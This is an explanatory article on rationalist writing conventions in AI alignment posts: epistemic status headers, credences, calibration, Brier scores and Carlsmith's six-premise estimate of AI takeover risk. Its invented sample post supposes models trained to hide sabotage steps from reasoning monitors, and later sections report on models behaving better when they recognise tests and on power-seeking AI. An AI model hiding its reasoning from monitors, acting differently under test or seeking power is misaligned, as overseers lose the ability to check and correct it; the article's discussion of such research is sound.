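# Rationalist writing conventions in AI alignment posts

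## LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and their writing conventions

AI alignment research studies how to make powerful AI systems act in accordance with human values. Much of it first appears as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and many of these posts follow conventions that readers of scientific journals will find odd. An author may open with a note on how far to trust the post, state their confidence in the main claim as a percentage, and say near the end what evidence would overturn it. These conventions come from the rationalist community, a loose movement that grew up around LessWrong. Its members try to improve their reasoning, largely with ideas from probability theory and psychology.

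### The two websites

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for people who had liked the Sequences, about 700 blog posts on reasoning that he wrote between 2006 and 2009. LessWrong's *New User's Guide*, written by the site's lead moderator, describes the site's subject as human rationality, and calls one way of reasoning more rational than another if it more often leads to true beliefs and good decisions. From the start, Yudkowsky hoped that people who reasoned better would also think better about AI.

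Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong, but moderators read each new user's first post and first comment before it goes live. They look for a grasp of the basics taught in the Sequences, such as reasoning with probabilities and being curious about where one might be wrong. They hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard than other newcomers. Rejected submissions appear on a public page without the user's name.

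The Alignment Forum is narrower than LessWrong and harder to join. It succeeded the Agent Foundations Forum and officially opened on 29 October 2018, according to the EA Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*. The LessWrong team runs it on the same software and database, and everything posted there also appears on LessWrong. In 2021, when administrators last overhauled the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, the forum had between 50 and 100 members. Members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Working on alignment for a living was not enough to qualify for membership. Non-members could write on LessWrong and hope that a member or an administrator would promote the post, or they could submit it to the forum directly and get a decision within three days, during which LessWrong readers could already see and discuss it.

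Being a member of the Alignment Forum is more like being a curator than an author, as an administrator told a critic in the comments on *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. The administrator added that most people with posts on the forum are not members, and that the forum is closed because almost every researcher the team consulted before the launch said they would not take part in an open one, given the quality of most online discussion. The critic, who had applied three times and could not reply to comments on a co-authored post, thought the process was passive, because it meant posting on LessWrong and waiting, and warned that the forum could look like an old boys' club. The policy gives outsiders who want alignment researchers to read their posts some reason to write the way LessWrong users do.

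### Karma and the agreement vote

Readers of both sites vote on posts and comments, and these votes determine the karma, or score, of each post, comment and user. The standard advice is to upvote what one wants to see more of. A vote's weight depends on the voter's karma and on whether the vote is ordinary or strong. On the scale that jimrandomh and other contributors set out on LessWrong, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. A strong vote, cast by holding the button down, is worth one point from a new user, six from a user with 1,000 karma and 16 from a user with 500,000. Together, two strong votes from users with 100,000 karma are worth 26 points, as much as ordinary votes from 26 new users. The Alignment Forum keeps a separate karma score.

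Comments on LessWrong have a separate agreement vote, so a reader can upvote a comment for being well argued and still mark disagreement with its conclusion. LessWrong introduced this vote in 2022, and the EA Forum, a sister site for the effective altruism movement, copied it about two months later. On both sites, agreement votes don't affect karma. Posts had no agreement vote when LessWrong's lead moderator wrote the guide for new users, though the moderator asked voters to apply the same distinction to posts. A post's karma may therefore mix approval of the work with agreement with its conclusion. Established users' votes count for more, so karma also leans towards their views and is a poor substitute for checking whether the post is right.

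### Publishing without journal review

In 2021, the administrators of the AI Alignment Forum argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best means of collaboration, but that a well-designed forum now served the young field better because publication is immediate and readers' votes partly serve the purpose of peer review. Their rule of thumb was that anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab belonged on the forum.

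The reason researchers most readily give for not publishing through conferences and journals is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety research non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* (2025) that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in work on the newest models. In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer cites, David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons alignment researchers outside universities had given for not publishing in the usual places: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy.

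It is hard to say how much of the field's work appears on these forums. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 papers from the main preprint server, where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in journals. Theoretical work tended to be on the forum and applied work on the server. They then trained a classifier to recognise alignment research, and it found another 4,621 papers, so their first count was much too low. Even then, the forum held less than half of alignment research, but it held a large part of the theory, which someone reading only journals would have missed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, leaves out both forums and acknowledges the gap. Informal publishing has also spread beyond the forums. In *Hello World*, OpenAI's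 alignment team describes its blog as a kind of lab notebook for ideas too early or too narrow for a full paper.

Posts get criticism, some of it very good. But in April 2026 the founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal meant to provide more reliable review, wrote that feedback on informal work is extremely uneven, and that all but the most popular pieces often lack deep expert review. A commenter under *Review AI Alignment posts*, a call for trial reviews of such posts, doubted that typical commenters on the two forums know enough machine learning to judge the details of a paper in that field. In the summer of 2026 the journal was taking papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October.

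Readers of formal alignment papers may also depend heavily on what the authors choose to tell them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. This was a pilot with a single coder, and within its margin of error the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. Readers of forum posts depend more on the author's account, because no referee or editor could insist on a missing caveat before publication. They have to judge from the post itself what the author did and how sure the author is, and the conventions are supposed to help them do so.

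### The conventions in one post

The following post is invented. The letters mark the conventions, and the table beneath it defines them.

> *Monitors that read a model's reasoning will catch less and less sabotage*
>
> Epistemic status: two weekends of tests on one small model. Nobody has repeated them, and I would not base a decision on this post alone. (a)
>
> Developers often check an AI system by having a second model, the monitor, read the reasoning that the first one writes out before it acts. In my tests the monitor missed more sabotage after each round of training. This may (b) mean that training teaches models to leave out the steps that would give them away. I put 70% (c) on some published test of a large model showing the same decline by the end of next year.
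>
> People who trust monitors usually tell me that models have no motive to hide anything. There is a better argument for their side: sabotage that does real damage takes planning, and a model cannot plan that far without writing the plan down. I still disagree, because my small model carried out a three-step plan and wrote down none of it. (d)
>
> As I understand them, these people think that monitors will miss small harms and catch large ones. If you hold this view and would not put it that way, please tell me. (e)
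>
> My worry rests on models being able to plan without writing the plan out. If I stopped believing that, I would mostly trust monitors. (f)
>
> If someone runs my test on a model ten times the size and the monitor gets no worse, I will go down to 30%. (g)
>
> Crocker's rules apply in the comments. (h)

| Mark | Convention | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| a | Epistemic status | A short note, usually at the top of a post, on how far and on what grounds the author believes it |
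| b | Hedge | A word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim; common in all scientific prose |
| c | Credence | A degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1 |
| d | Steelmanning | Answering a stronger version of an argument than the one its author gave |
| e | Ideological Turing Test | A test of whether someone can state an opposing view so well that its holders take the speaker for one of their own; here the author invites readers to run it |
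| f | Crux | A belief such that, if it changed, the holder's view on the question under dispute would change substantially; a double crux is one on which two people disagree and which is a crux for both |
| g | Saying what would change one's mind | Naming in advance an observation that would move the author, and ideally how far |
| h | Crocker's rules | A person's declaration that others may be as blunt with them as they like and that they take responsibility for their own reaction |

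Few real posts follow these conventions as fully as this one. Reinstein, who works on The Unjournal, a project to improve how researchers evaluate work in economics and policy, announced a tool that collects stated cruxes and "what would change my mind" lines from LessWrong and the EA Forum. Reinstein writes that posts there "sometimes" contain them. Stating probabilities as numbers has firmer support in LessWrong's culture. The lead moderator's guide for new users gives the example of a writer who says something has a 1% chance or less where others would call it extremely unlikely.

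### Credence, calibration and honesty

The 70% in the sample post is a credence, and events can count against it. If next year ends without such a test, the prediction was false. By contrast, no event could disprove the claim in the post's preceding sentence that training "may" have taught the models to hide their steps.

A single failed prediction is little evidence about an author, however, because someone who gives 70% expects to be wrong three times in ten. Calibration has to be judged over many claims. An author is well calibrated if, for every probability *p*, a share of about *p* of the claims given that probability come true, so about seven of ten claims at 70% should be true. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If half the answers to a set of questions are yes, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which ones. Scoring rules,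 which grade forecasts against outcomes, take account of this.

Honesty and calibration are different virtues. Honest authors say what they believe, while calibrated authors believe it to the right degree. Suppose a researcher feels 90% sure of each of ten claims, writes 90% beside each, and turns out to be right about six. The researcher was honest but badly calibrated. If they had privately been 60% sure of each claim but written 90% because bolder posts get more readers, their beliefs would have been calibrated but their writing dishonest.

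Both writers have published ten claims at 90% confidence and been right about six, so their records look the same. A reader with the complete record could see that the numbers were too high, but not whether the cause was poor judgement or exaggeration. Track records can therefore test whether the conventions go with better calibration, at least for claims definite enough to check. It is harder to find out whether the conventions make anyone more honest, because that requires some evidence of what the author privately thought.

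### Signals

Using a convention can also be a signal, meaning an observable act from which others infer a hidden trait of the person who does it, such as care, expertise or membership of a group. The person need not intend the inference.

*An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a new journal, and a commenter remarked that the text seemed to address LessWrong users rather than the wider body of researchers who might want to publish there. Asked for examples, the commenter listed phrases such as "key bets", "counterfactually positive impact" and "This project could fail". A reply attributed the wording more to how the team tended to talk than to an effort to address LessWrong. Most of the listed phrases are jargon that any group might pick up, but "This project could fail" introduced a frank paragraph on how the journal might waste researchers' time or make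 it harder to pick out good work in the field. The phrase gave readers a real warning, and it also showed at least one of them which circles the writers moved in.

Each of these conventions may inform readers, identify insiders, or do both. Most are easy to imitate. Anyone who has read a dozen LessWrong posts can type "epistemic status" above their own, and new users have a motive to, since moderators look for signs that they have absorbed the site's way of thinking. If the conventions are informative, claims made with 90% confidence should come true more often than claims made with 60%, and authors who name a result that would change their minds should change them when that result arrives. Posts could look much the same if the conventions only identified insiders, but the stated probabilities and promises might then be unrelated to what happens afterwards.

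## Epistemic status headers

The epistemic status header began as one blogger's way of marking which old essays they still believed. Writers now use it to report probabilities, hours of work, professional background and even their mood while writing. Some disputes about headers arise because readers expected one kind of information and got another.

### From belief markers to free text

The blogger muflax marked the pages of a personal website to show whether muflax still believed a piece, believed part of it or had never believed it. In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explained that a change of mind seemed a poor reason to throw away old texts, but that visitors might mistake an unmarked text for a current opinion.

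Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about psychology, statistics and AI, borrowed the idea and changed what the marker measured. Rice, who keeps notes on the practice, quotes Branwen's explanation that a word at the top of each essay gives a subjective probability, based on how well supported the essay is or how likely its overall ideas are to be right. These two can differ, since a short essay in defence of common sense may offer little support for a claim that is very probably true.

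Branwen took the words from a thesis on the language of American intelligence. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied how analysts had worded the key judgements of National Intelligence Estimates, the formal assessments that US agencies prepare for policymakers, from the 1950s to the 2000s. Their favourite word by far was "will", with over 700 occurrences, and "will" leaves no room for doubt. The list that bears Kesselman's name ties each expression to a range:

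| Expression | Probability |
|---|---|
| Certainty | 100% |
| Almost certain | 86–99% |
| Highly likely | 71–85% |
| Likely | 56–70% |
| Chances a little better (or less) | 46–55% |
| Unlikely | 31–45% |
| Highly unlikely | 16–30% |
| Remote | 1–15% |
| Impossibility | 0% |

Branwen replaced the clumsy middle phrase with "possible". In everyday English that word can also mean "not ruled out", so a reader who doesn't know the list could mistake a 50% claim for a 5% one. Branwen's version also lacks "almost certain", which leaves it unclear what to call a claim at 90%. The omission may come from an early faulty copy of the list, which gave "highly likely" the range 86–99% and had no word for 71–85%. The words also fit some subjects badly. An author who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% would have to call it "remote", which few readers would take as a warning.

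The current *Manual of Style* for Branwen's website keeps the eight words and adds "fiction", "log" (for data and memoirs) and "emotional" for writing that makes no ordinary claim. Each essay has separate fields for its status, the author's confidence and its importance. Branwen tries to avoid hedging in the essays, even at the risk of claiming too much. The status word at the top therefore has to express doubt that the text leaves out, and a reader who follows a link into the middle of an essay will miss it.

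Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replaced the fixed vocabulary with free text. Appleton's *Epistemic Disclosure* gives examples of his headers, from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original". Free text let Alexander add useful information about originality, which Kesselman's scale doesn't cover, but it made headers hard to compare. The LessWrong user quanticle, who traced this history in a comment on Raemon's *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (2018), thought that Alexander used the header mainly as a disclaimer on wildly speculative posts.

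By the end of 2016, the LessWrong post *Epistemic Effort* had welcomed the header's "critical mass of adoption". Alignment authors adopted it too. Fifteen later posts link to Raemon's page about headers. Three of the first five that LessWrong lists concern alignment, including an overview of the work of the field's research groups. The authors probably linked to the page to explain their own headers.

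Nobody seems to have published a count of how many posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum carry a header, so "critical mass" remains one user's impression. An easy first step would be to search Kirchner and colleagues' collection of Alignment Forum posts for "epistemic status", though this rough count would miss headers under other names and include posts that merely discuss the practice.

### What a header can report

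Users disagree about what "epistemic status" means. Some think it should give the reasons for confidence, such as "it's in a textbook", while others expect the degree of confidence. Appleton's description covers both, as well as the effort that went into the research. In a comment on Raemon's proposal, the user Pattern listed more uses, including legal disclaimers ("I am not a nutritionist") and instructions to skip the post if one dislikes politics or heavy mathematics.

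Six kinds of information come up often enough to keep apart: confidence, grounds, effort, expertise, completeness and mood. Take an invented header above a post on safety testing, whose main point is that AI models behave better when they can tell that someone is testing them:

> Epistemic status: a bit rambly, but I've been worrying about this for ages and feel pretty good about the main point.

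An explicit version might go as follows.

| Kind of information | Rewritten header |
|---|---|
| Confidence | 75% that most leading models behave better in tests they recognise than in real use. |
| Grounds | Two published experiments and an argument about incentives. I ran nothing myself. |
| Effort | Six hours of reading and writing. One colleague read a draft and disliked the argument about incentives. |
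| Expertise | I study the inner workings of models and have never built a safety test. |
| Completeness | First draft. The part on what to do about it is missing. |
| Mood | Written in a gloomy week. The tone is darker than my 75%. |

The original header touched only vaguely on four of these and left out grounds and expertise. For example, "for ages" could mean 200 hours of study or a year of occasional unease.

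No entry in the table can replace another. An author may work on a question for months and end up at 50%, or be nearly certain after ten minutes because the post repeats a standard result. Grounds are the most useful entry for someone who reads several posts on the same subject. If three authors each give 75% and all rely on the same two experiments, a reader who sees only the confidences might count the same evidence three times. Mood is useful when, as here, it warns that the prose will sound more confident or more pessimistic than the author's estimate.

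Six lines is a lot to put above a short post. An author with room for two would do best to state how confident they are in a specific claim and what that confidence is based on.

### The 2018 proposal for a fixed field

In August 2018 Raemon, who works on LessWrong, suggested making the header an official part of the form in which authors submit posts. Raemon wanted the site to deserve a reputation for sound reasoning, but also wanted people with half-formed ideas to be able to play with them. A header could announce which sort of discussion a post was ready for. The form would have a box for free text and a menu with four options:

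- Empty, for older posts and for posts that fit nowhere else.
- Exploratory, for brainstorming and other early ideas, which critics should take in the same playful spirit.
- My Best Guess, for an idea that the author is pretty sure is good and that is ready for serious criticism.
- Authoritative, for a strong or clear-cut claim that the author is confident has legible evidence behind it.

Raemon had in mind a post that the blogger Sarah Constantin had written in a tone much more confident than she was. When readers complained, she said that she found it harder to think while choosing words modest enough to please them. A separate field for epistemic status would let an author write boldly and still state their doubts.

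Quanticle supported the menu on the condition that it replaced free text. Quanticle argued that headers were supposed to let readers quickly see and compare authors' confidence, but free text had turned them into a place for authors to show how "witty and subversive" they were. One of quanticle's friends had a Tumblr blog of epistemic statuses with nothing epistemic about them. Raemon had also noticed more jokes over the past year and wanted to discourage them, but thought the drawbacks of forcing every header into a single list were too great. Quanticle then suggested, as a compromise, a text box of about 140 characters that would open only after the author had picked an option. A LessWrong developer replied that the team had roughly this in mind.

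Another user, Vladimir Nesov, objected that fixed categories lose nuance, comparing them to a multiple-choice test where every answer is slightly wrong but you have to pick one. Quanticle replied that losing nuance is a drawback for the writer but helps the reader, who gets fixed points of comparison and could even have the software filter posts by category.

That answer holds only if authors use the categories in the same way, and there is reason to doubt that they would. The menu combines how confident an author is with the kind of evidence the author can show. Someone who is very sure of a claim because of private experience at an AI company is doing more than guessing, but cannot choose Authoritative without legible evidence. Raemon had not tried the labels on a sample of existing posts when a commenter asked about it. Two posts labeled My Best Guess might have looked comparable while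 differing as much as two posts with free-text headers.

Adam Zerner defended free-text headers. He thought readers can infer a good deal from even the one-word header "Casual", namely that the author did little research and is probably neither very confident nor very doubtful, since they would likely have mentioned either. Said Achmiz replied that such inferences depend on shared background that even a longtime reader often lacked. Gordon Seidoh Worley preferred to drop headers and have authors discuss their confidence in the body of the post.

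LessWrong does not seem to have built the field. Authors still type the header into the post themselves, in whatever words they like.

### Epistemic effort

*Epistemic Effort* had already proposed a different fix, in which authors would write down what they did to make sure the post was accurate instead of how confident they felt. The suggested steps begin with thinking about the subject "musingly" and spending five minutes, by a timer, looking for flaws. More demanding steps include talking to people whose judgement the author respects, planning a test, running a test, reviewing the literature and running a randomised controlled trial. The post's own header reports five minutes of serious thought, a little thought about testing and 45 minutes of writing. It also gives a probability of more than 80% that the idea was worth trying, so the proposal's author did not think that effort could replace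 confidence altogether.

A list of the steps a writer took is harder to fudge than a statement of confidence such as "fairly confident", which can never be shown to be false. A literature review, for example, either took place or didn't. The proposal's author also hoped that people who expected to list their steps would take more of them, and gave the post itself as an example. It began as two quick paragraphs and grew because the author felt obliged to follow its advice. This is weak evidence, since it is a single anecdote from the person with the most reason to believe the proposal works.

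Several readers objected that effort is a poor guide to quality. One wrote that five minutes' thought from the economist Robin Hanson will probably beat five hours' research by an average economics student. The proposal's author answered that readers who know Hanson can allow for this. But newcomers to the site can't make that adjustment, and a line about the writer's expertise would help them more than one about effort.

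Another commenter pointed out that the scale mixes work with testing, since someone can work for a long time on an idea without testing it against evidence, or run a simple test with hardly any thought. The commenter would have preferred a "falsifiability status", running from claims that almost anyone could test in minutes to claims that nobody could ever test. The objection matters more for alignment than for most subjects, because the Alignment Forum holds so much of the field's theory. "Two hundred hours of work" above an argument about machines that do not exist yet may be true but give readers little indication of whether the argument is right. *Epistemic Effort* was edited to accept the point and make clear that the scale should climb quickly towards real tests.

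The proposal might also discourage people from posting. One reader observed that admitting low confidence can help a shy author to post, but admitting that a modest post took all day might only embarrass them. Others expected the proposal to encourage posting, since an author who wrote "thought about it musingly" could share a half-formed idea without being judged for it.

### Publishing unfinished ideas

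Devon Zuegel, a blogger, defended headers on this ground in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (Zuegel, 2018). She had written an essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale, as in Singapore. She had researched it well but could argue the opposite just as well, so she left it in a folder for years. Then she described it to a friend and noticed that she was comfortable doing so because she could explain how unsure she was. A header let her do the same on her blog. Readers praised her for the practice, which amused her because she had adopted it as a trick for publishing half-baked ideas.

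She also came to see that when a header shows how the author reached a conclusion, readers who disagree can more easily find the step they reject. Headers also let an author try out an odd idea without staking their identity on it, and later admit with some dignity that they were wrong.

Whether these headers benefit readers depends on what the author would have done without them. If the Singapore essay would otherwise have stayed unpublished, the header gave readers an essay they would not have had. But Zuegel also says that stating her effort lets her stop polishing sooner, and in that case readers get a worse essay than they otherwise would have. Alignment forums face the same tradeoff. A rough idea may save a colleague months of work if it appears early, but a hundred rough ideas use up the attention of expert reviewers, who were already too scarce according to the founders of the Alignment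 Journal. A header can help those reviewers choose what to skip if the author is frank enough in it to put them off.

### One header over several claims

In her own header, Zuegel expresses high confidence in her account of her experience and somewhat lower confidence that other people's experience is similar. Most headers give only one level of confidence, even though most posts make several claims.

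Suppose the post on safety testing now reports an experiment and makes three claims, each of which can be true only if the one before it is. The author is 95% sure of the first, that a small model behaved better when it could recognise a test. If that is true, the author gives a 70% probability to the second, that large models do the same. If both are true, the author gives a 60% probability to the third, that current tests make large models look safer than they are. The probability of the second claim is then 0.95 × 0.70, or about 67%, and that of the third is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.60, or about 40%.

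In Kesselman's terms, the three claims are almost certain, likely and unlikely. Their average is 67%, so an author who wants one word for the whole post might honestly write "likely". A reader who applies that word to the conclusion will believe it, though the author thinks it is probably false. Raemon saw the need for something more fine-grained and mentioned a separate feature that LessWrong's team was considering, which would let a post attach probabilities to individual claims and let other users add their own.

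A conclusion can also deserve more confidence than any single line of evidence for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the developer of the Claude models assesses their dangers, states its confidence in each claim separately. One of its main claims is that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a hidden and general tendency towards harmful aims, is very unlikely. Four lines of evidence support this claim, but none of them alone supports more than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the odds of a danger start even and each line of evidence divides them by four, one line brings the probability down to 20% and a second, independent line to about 6%. The combined evidence is this strong only if the lines are independent. Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than it believes, and that one mistake could weaken several lines at once. A single header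 for the whole report could not have shown readers where to look for such a weakness.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

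Knowing the reason for a conclusion helps readers judge whether it will apply to later models. If METR had agreed because the safeguards were good, its agreement might have carried over to the next model, as long as the safeguards kept up. But METR agreed because the model's capabilities were limited, so the basis for its agreement weakens with every stronger model Anthropic trains. "Fairly confident that the risk is low" would have been accurate, but it would have left out this reason.

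Jurkovic and colleagues also open with a note that serves as a good header. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. They add that it redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. In an earlier review of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) describes its evidence in more detail. It separates public evidence from what Anthropic shared privately, and notes that it did not make its measurements of the model's abilities specifically for that review.

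Writers can express different levels of certainty briefly. The summary of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, expresses two in one sentence: METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses a ten-word heading for a passage on METR's doubts about the method and its agreement that risk was low. A forum post's header could be similarly brief: "I think the risk is low, mainly because today's models are too weak to do great harm. I wouldn't rely on this for next year's."

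## Stated probabilities and calibration

A percentage beside a single claim makes it clearer what the author is confident about than a header that covers a whole post. Readers still need to know what kind of claim it is, because only some kinds ever turn out clearly true or false.

### What "70%" asserts

The invented post on monitors gives a 70% probability that a certain test result will be published by the end of next year, which anyone can check after the deadline. Someone who means 70% should be indifferent between two bets for the same prize, one that pays if the result is published and one that pays if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 70 red and 30 white balls is red.

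Suppose the author had instead put the 70% on the explanation that training taught the model to leave out the steps that would give it away. This is a claim about what the model would have done without the training, which nobody can observe directly. To let others score the claim, the author has to predict the result of an experiment, such as that a copy trained differently will keep writing down its plans. The author could be 70% sure of the explanation but only 55% sure that one experiment on a small model would support it.

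"I'm 70% confident in this argument" is even vaguer, because the confidence may be that the premises are true and support the conclusion, or only that the conclusion is true. Anyone who is 70% sure of the premises and the reasoning should be at least 70% sure of the conclusion, and may be much surer if other arguments also support it. If the conclusion predicts an event by a given date, readers can eventually score it, but the result won't show whether the argument was sound, since bad arguments sometimes have true conclusions.

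Even predictions of events can fail to resolve. Scott Alexander grades his forecasts every year, and in *2020 Predictions* on Astral Codex Ten, he threw out those that proved confusing or depended on something that never happened.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probabilities is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each claim, take the stated probability *p* and subtract the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Square the difference, then average over all *N* claims:

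Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Suppose an author states 20 claims at 90% and 15 come true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (15 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 20 = 0.21. If the author had written 75% beside every claim, the score would have been (15 × 0.0625 + 5 × 0.5625) / 20 = 0.1875. Overconfidence therefore worsened the score by 0.0225, which is the square of the 15-point gap between 90% and 75%.

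If the author had assigned 75% to all 20 claims, matching the base rate (the share that came true), the author would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have told readers which claims to rely on. A more discerning author might have put 90% on ten of the claims, nine of which came true, and 60% on the other ten, six of which did.

| Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
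| 50% for all 20 claims | No | 0.25 |
| 90% for all 20 | No | 0.21 |
| 75% for all 20 | Yes | 0.1875 |
| 90% for ten, 60% for ten | Yes | 0.165 |

The last two authors are equally well calibrated. The one in the bottom row scores better only because that author distinguishes likelier claims from less likely ones.

The Brier score also gives authors a reason to be honest. If someone believes a claim to degree *q* but writes *p*, their expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. This incentive works only on people who want a good average score. Zach Stein-Perlman finished eighth in a forecasting contest for 2022 on Astral Codex Ten, and he used his pseudonym to explain why his answers were not his true probabilities. He cared only about his chance of doing very well, and was willing to accept a slightly worse expected score to improve it. Forum authors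 who want karma have a similar motive to be bold, since readers vote long before anyone can compute a score.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to a whole argument about AI risk is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will permanently take power from humanity and so destroy most of its future's potential value. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

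| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that will not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
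| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figures can be multiplied only because each is conditional on the ones above it. The 65% for $1 trillion of damage, for example, applies only if safe systems have already proved much harder to build. Someone who estimated the probability of that damage without assuming this would get a lower figure and count the same doubt twice. Critics of long chains like this one call this error the multiple-stage fallacy.

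Small changes to each probability can change the product a lot. Raising the first five probabilities by ten percentage points each would make the product 12%, while lowering them by ten points each would make it 1.8%. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 50% for any of these premises, yet the two products differ by a factor of more than six. A ten-point increase also matters more when the probability is low. Going from 40% to 50% raises the product by a quarter, while going from 80% to 90% raises it by an eighth.

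Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises and got totals from about 1% to 40%. To see whether the number of steps had distorted the answer, he recast the argument as three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. He didn't think this check was worth much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He noted that the product is a lower bound for the danger he was studying, since AI systems could seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises. He would have added a percentage point or two for that.

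In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers cannot tell which ones he had changed. As the sums above show, he could have reached the new estimate without changing any one of them dramatically.

In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, worked through the same premises. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three and far more optimistic about the rest. For example, they gave the premise that humanity would lose power 5%, while he gave it 40%. Their median answers multiply to about 0.2%, but their median was 1% when they were asked directly for the chance that all six premises were true. The product of the medians need not equal the median overall estimate, but a fivefold gap is a good reason to ask for the overall probability as well as the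 probability of each premise.

### False precision

An obvious objection to "5%" is that it looks like a measurement, as if Carlsmith could tell 5% from 4% or 7%. He could not, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. He called it highly unstable and said his premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market, but people who repeat the number will seldom include these caveats.

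Carlsmith replies that a phrase such as "significant risk" would communicate his best guess less well and make it harder for others to disagree productively. Someone who uses the phrase still has some rough range in mind, and, as Carlsmith points out, people who try to influence the future are in effect betting on it whether or not they state the odds. Such phrases can also hide a change of mind. On Kesselman's list, "remote" covers everything from 1% to 15%, so a writer using the list could have gone from 5% to 12% without readers noticing.

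His reviewers' answers are good evidence for the reply. The philosopher David Thorstad put the overall risk at 0.00002% and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 65%. Those totals don't show that they nearly agreed on whether the systems would be feasible by 2070, at 75% and 77%. They disagreed sharply on whether safe systems would be much harder to build, which Thorstad put at 0.1% and Kokotajlo at 75%. If both had written in words, they could have spent a long time arguing about timelines before finding where they disagreed.

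The objection is therefore stronger against a bare figure than against stating probabilities at all. "About 5%, but other reasonable inputs give anything from 1% to 40%" does not mislead readers about its precision. It is hard to base a decision on such a wide range, but the range is wide because the evidence leaves that much uncertainty, and writing "significant risk" instead would only hide this.

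A more practical reason for leaving numbers out is the effort they take. One blogger in the effective altruism movement began by putting a probability on every major claim, and wrote a script that hid the figures behind a pop-up to preserve the look of the page. The blogger found this tiring and stopped after three posts. An author who gives numbers only for claims that readers might act on is more likely to continue long enough to build a record.

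### Calibration on quiz questions

LessWrong's surveys offer some evidence on whether people who like to state probabilities do it accurately. The 2012 survey, which drew 1,195 responses, asked for Thomas Bayes's birth year and for each person's confidence in the answer. Of those who said they were 50% confident, only 17% were right. That gap could reflect poor calibration or a shared mistake, and a single question can't separate the two. Bayes's famous essay was published after his death, when he would have been 62, so people who estimated his birth year by assuming he was young when it came out would all have guessed too late.

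A later survey gives a better picture because it asked ten questions. The 1,141 people who properly completed all ten expected to get 4.79 right on average and got 4.40, so they were overconfident by about four percentage points. For every ten percentage points of extra confidence, their answers were 9.1 points more likely to be right, compared with ten for a perfectly calibrated group. Their overconfidence would have been 5.4 points if the analyst had marked misspellings such as "mitochondira" as wrong.

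For comparison, readers of the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) were 72% sure of their answers to another ten questions and got 60% right, a gap of 12 points. LessWrong's users seem to do better, but the two groups answered different questions, and the choice of questions strongly affects the result. In the LessWrong survey, people were overconfident about which planet is densest (35% sure on average, 18% right) but underconfident about which state Barack Obama was born in (71% sure, 82% right).

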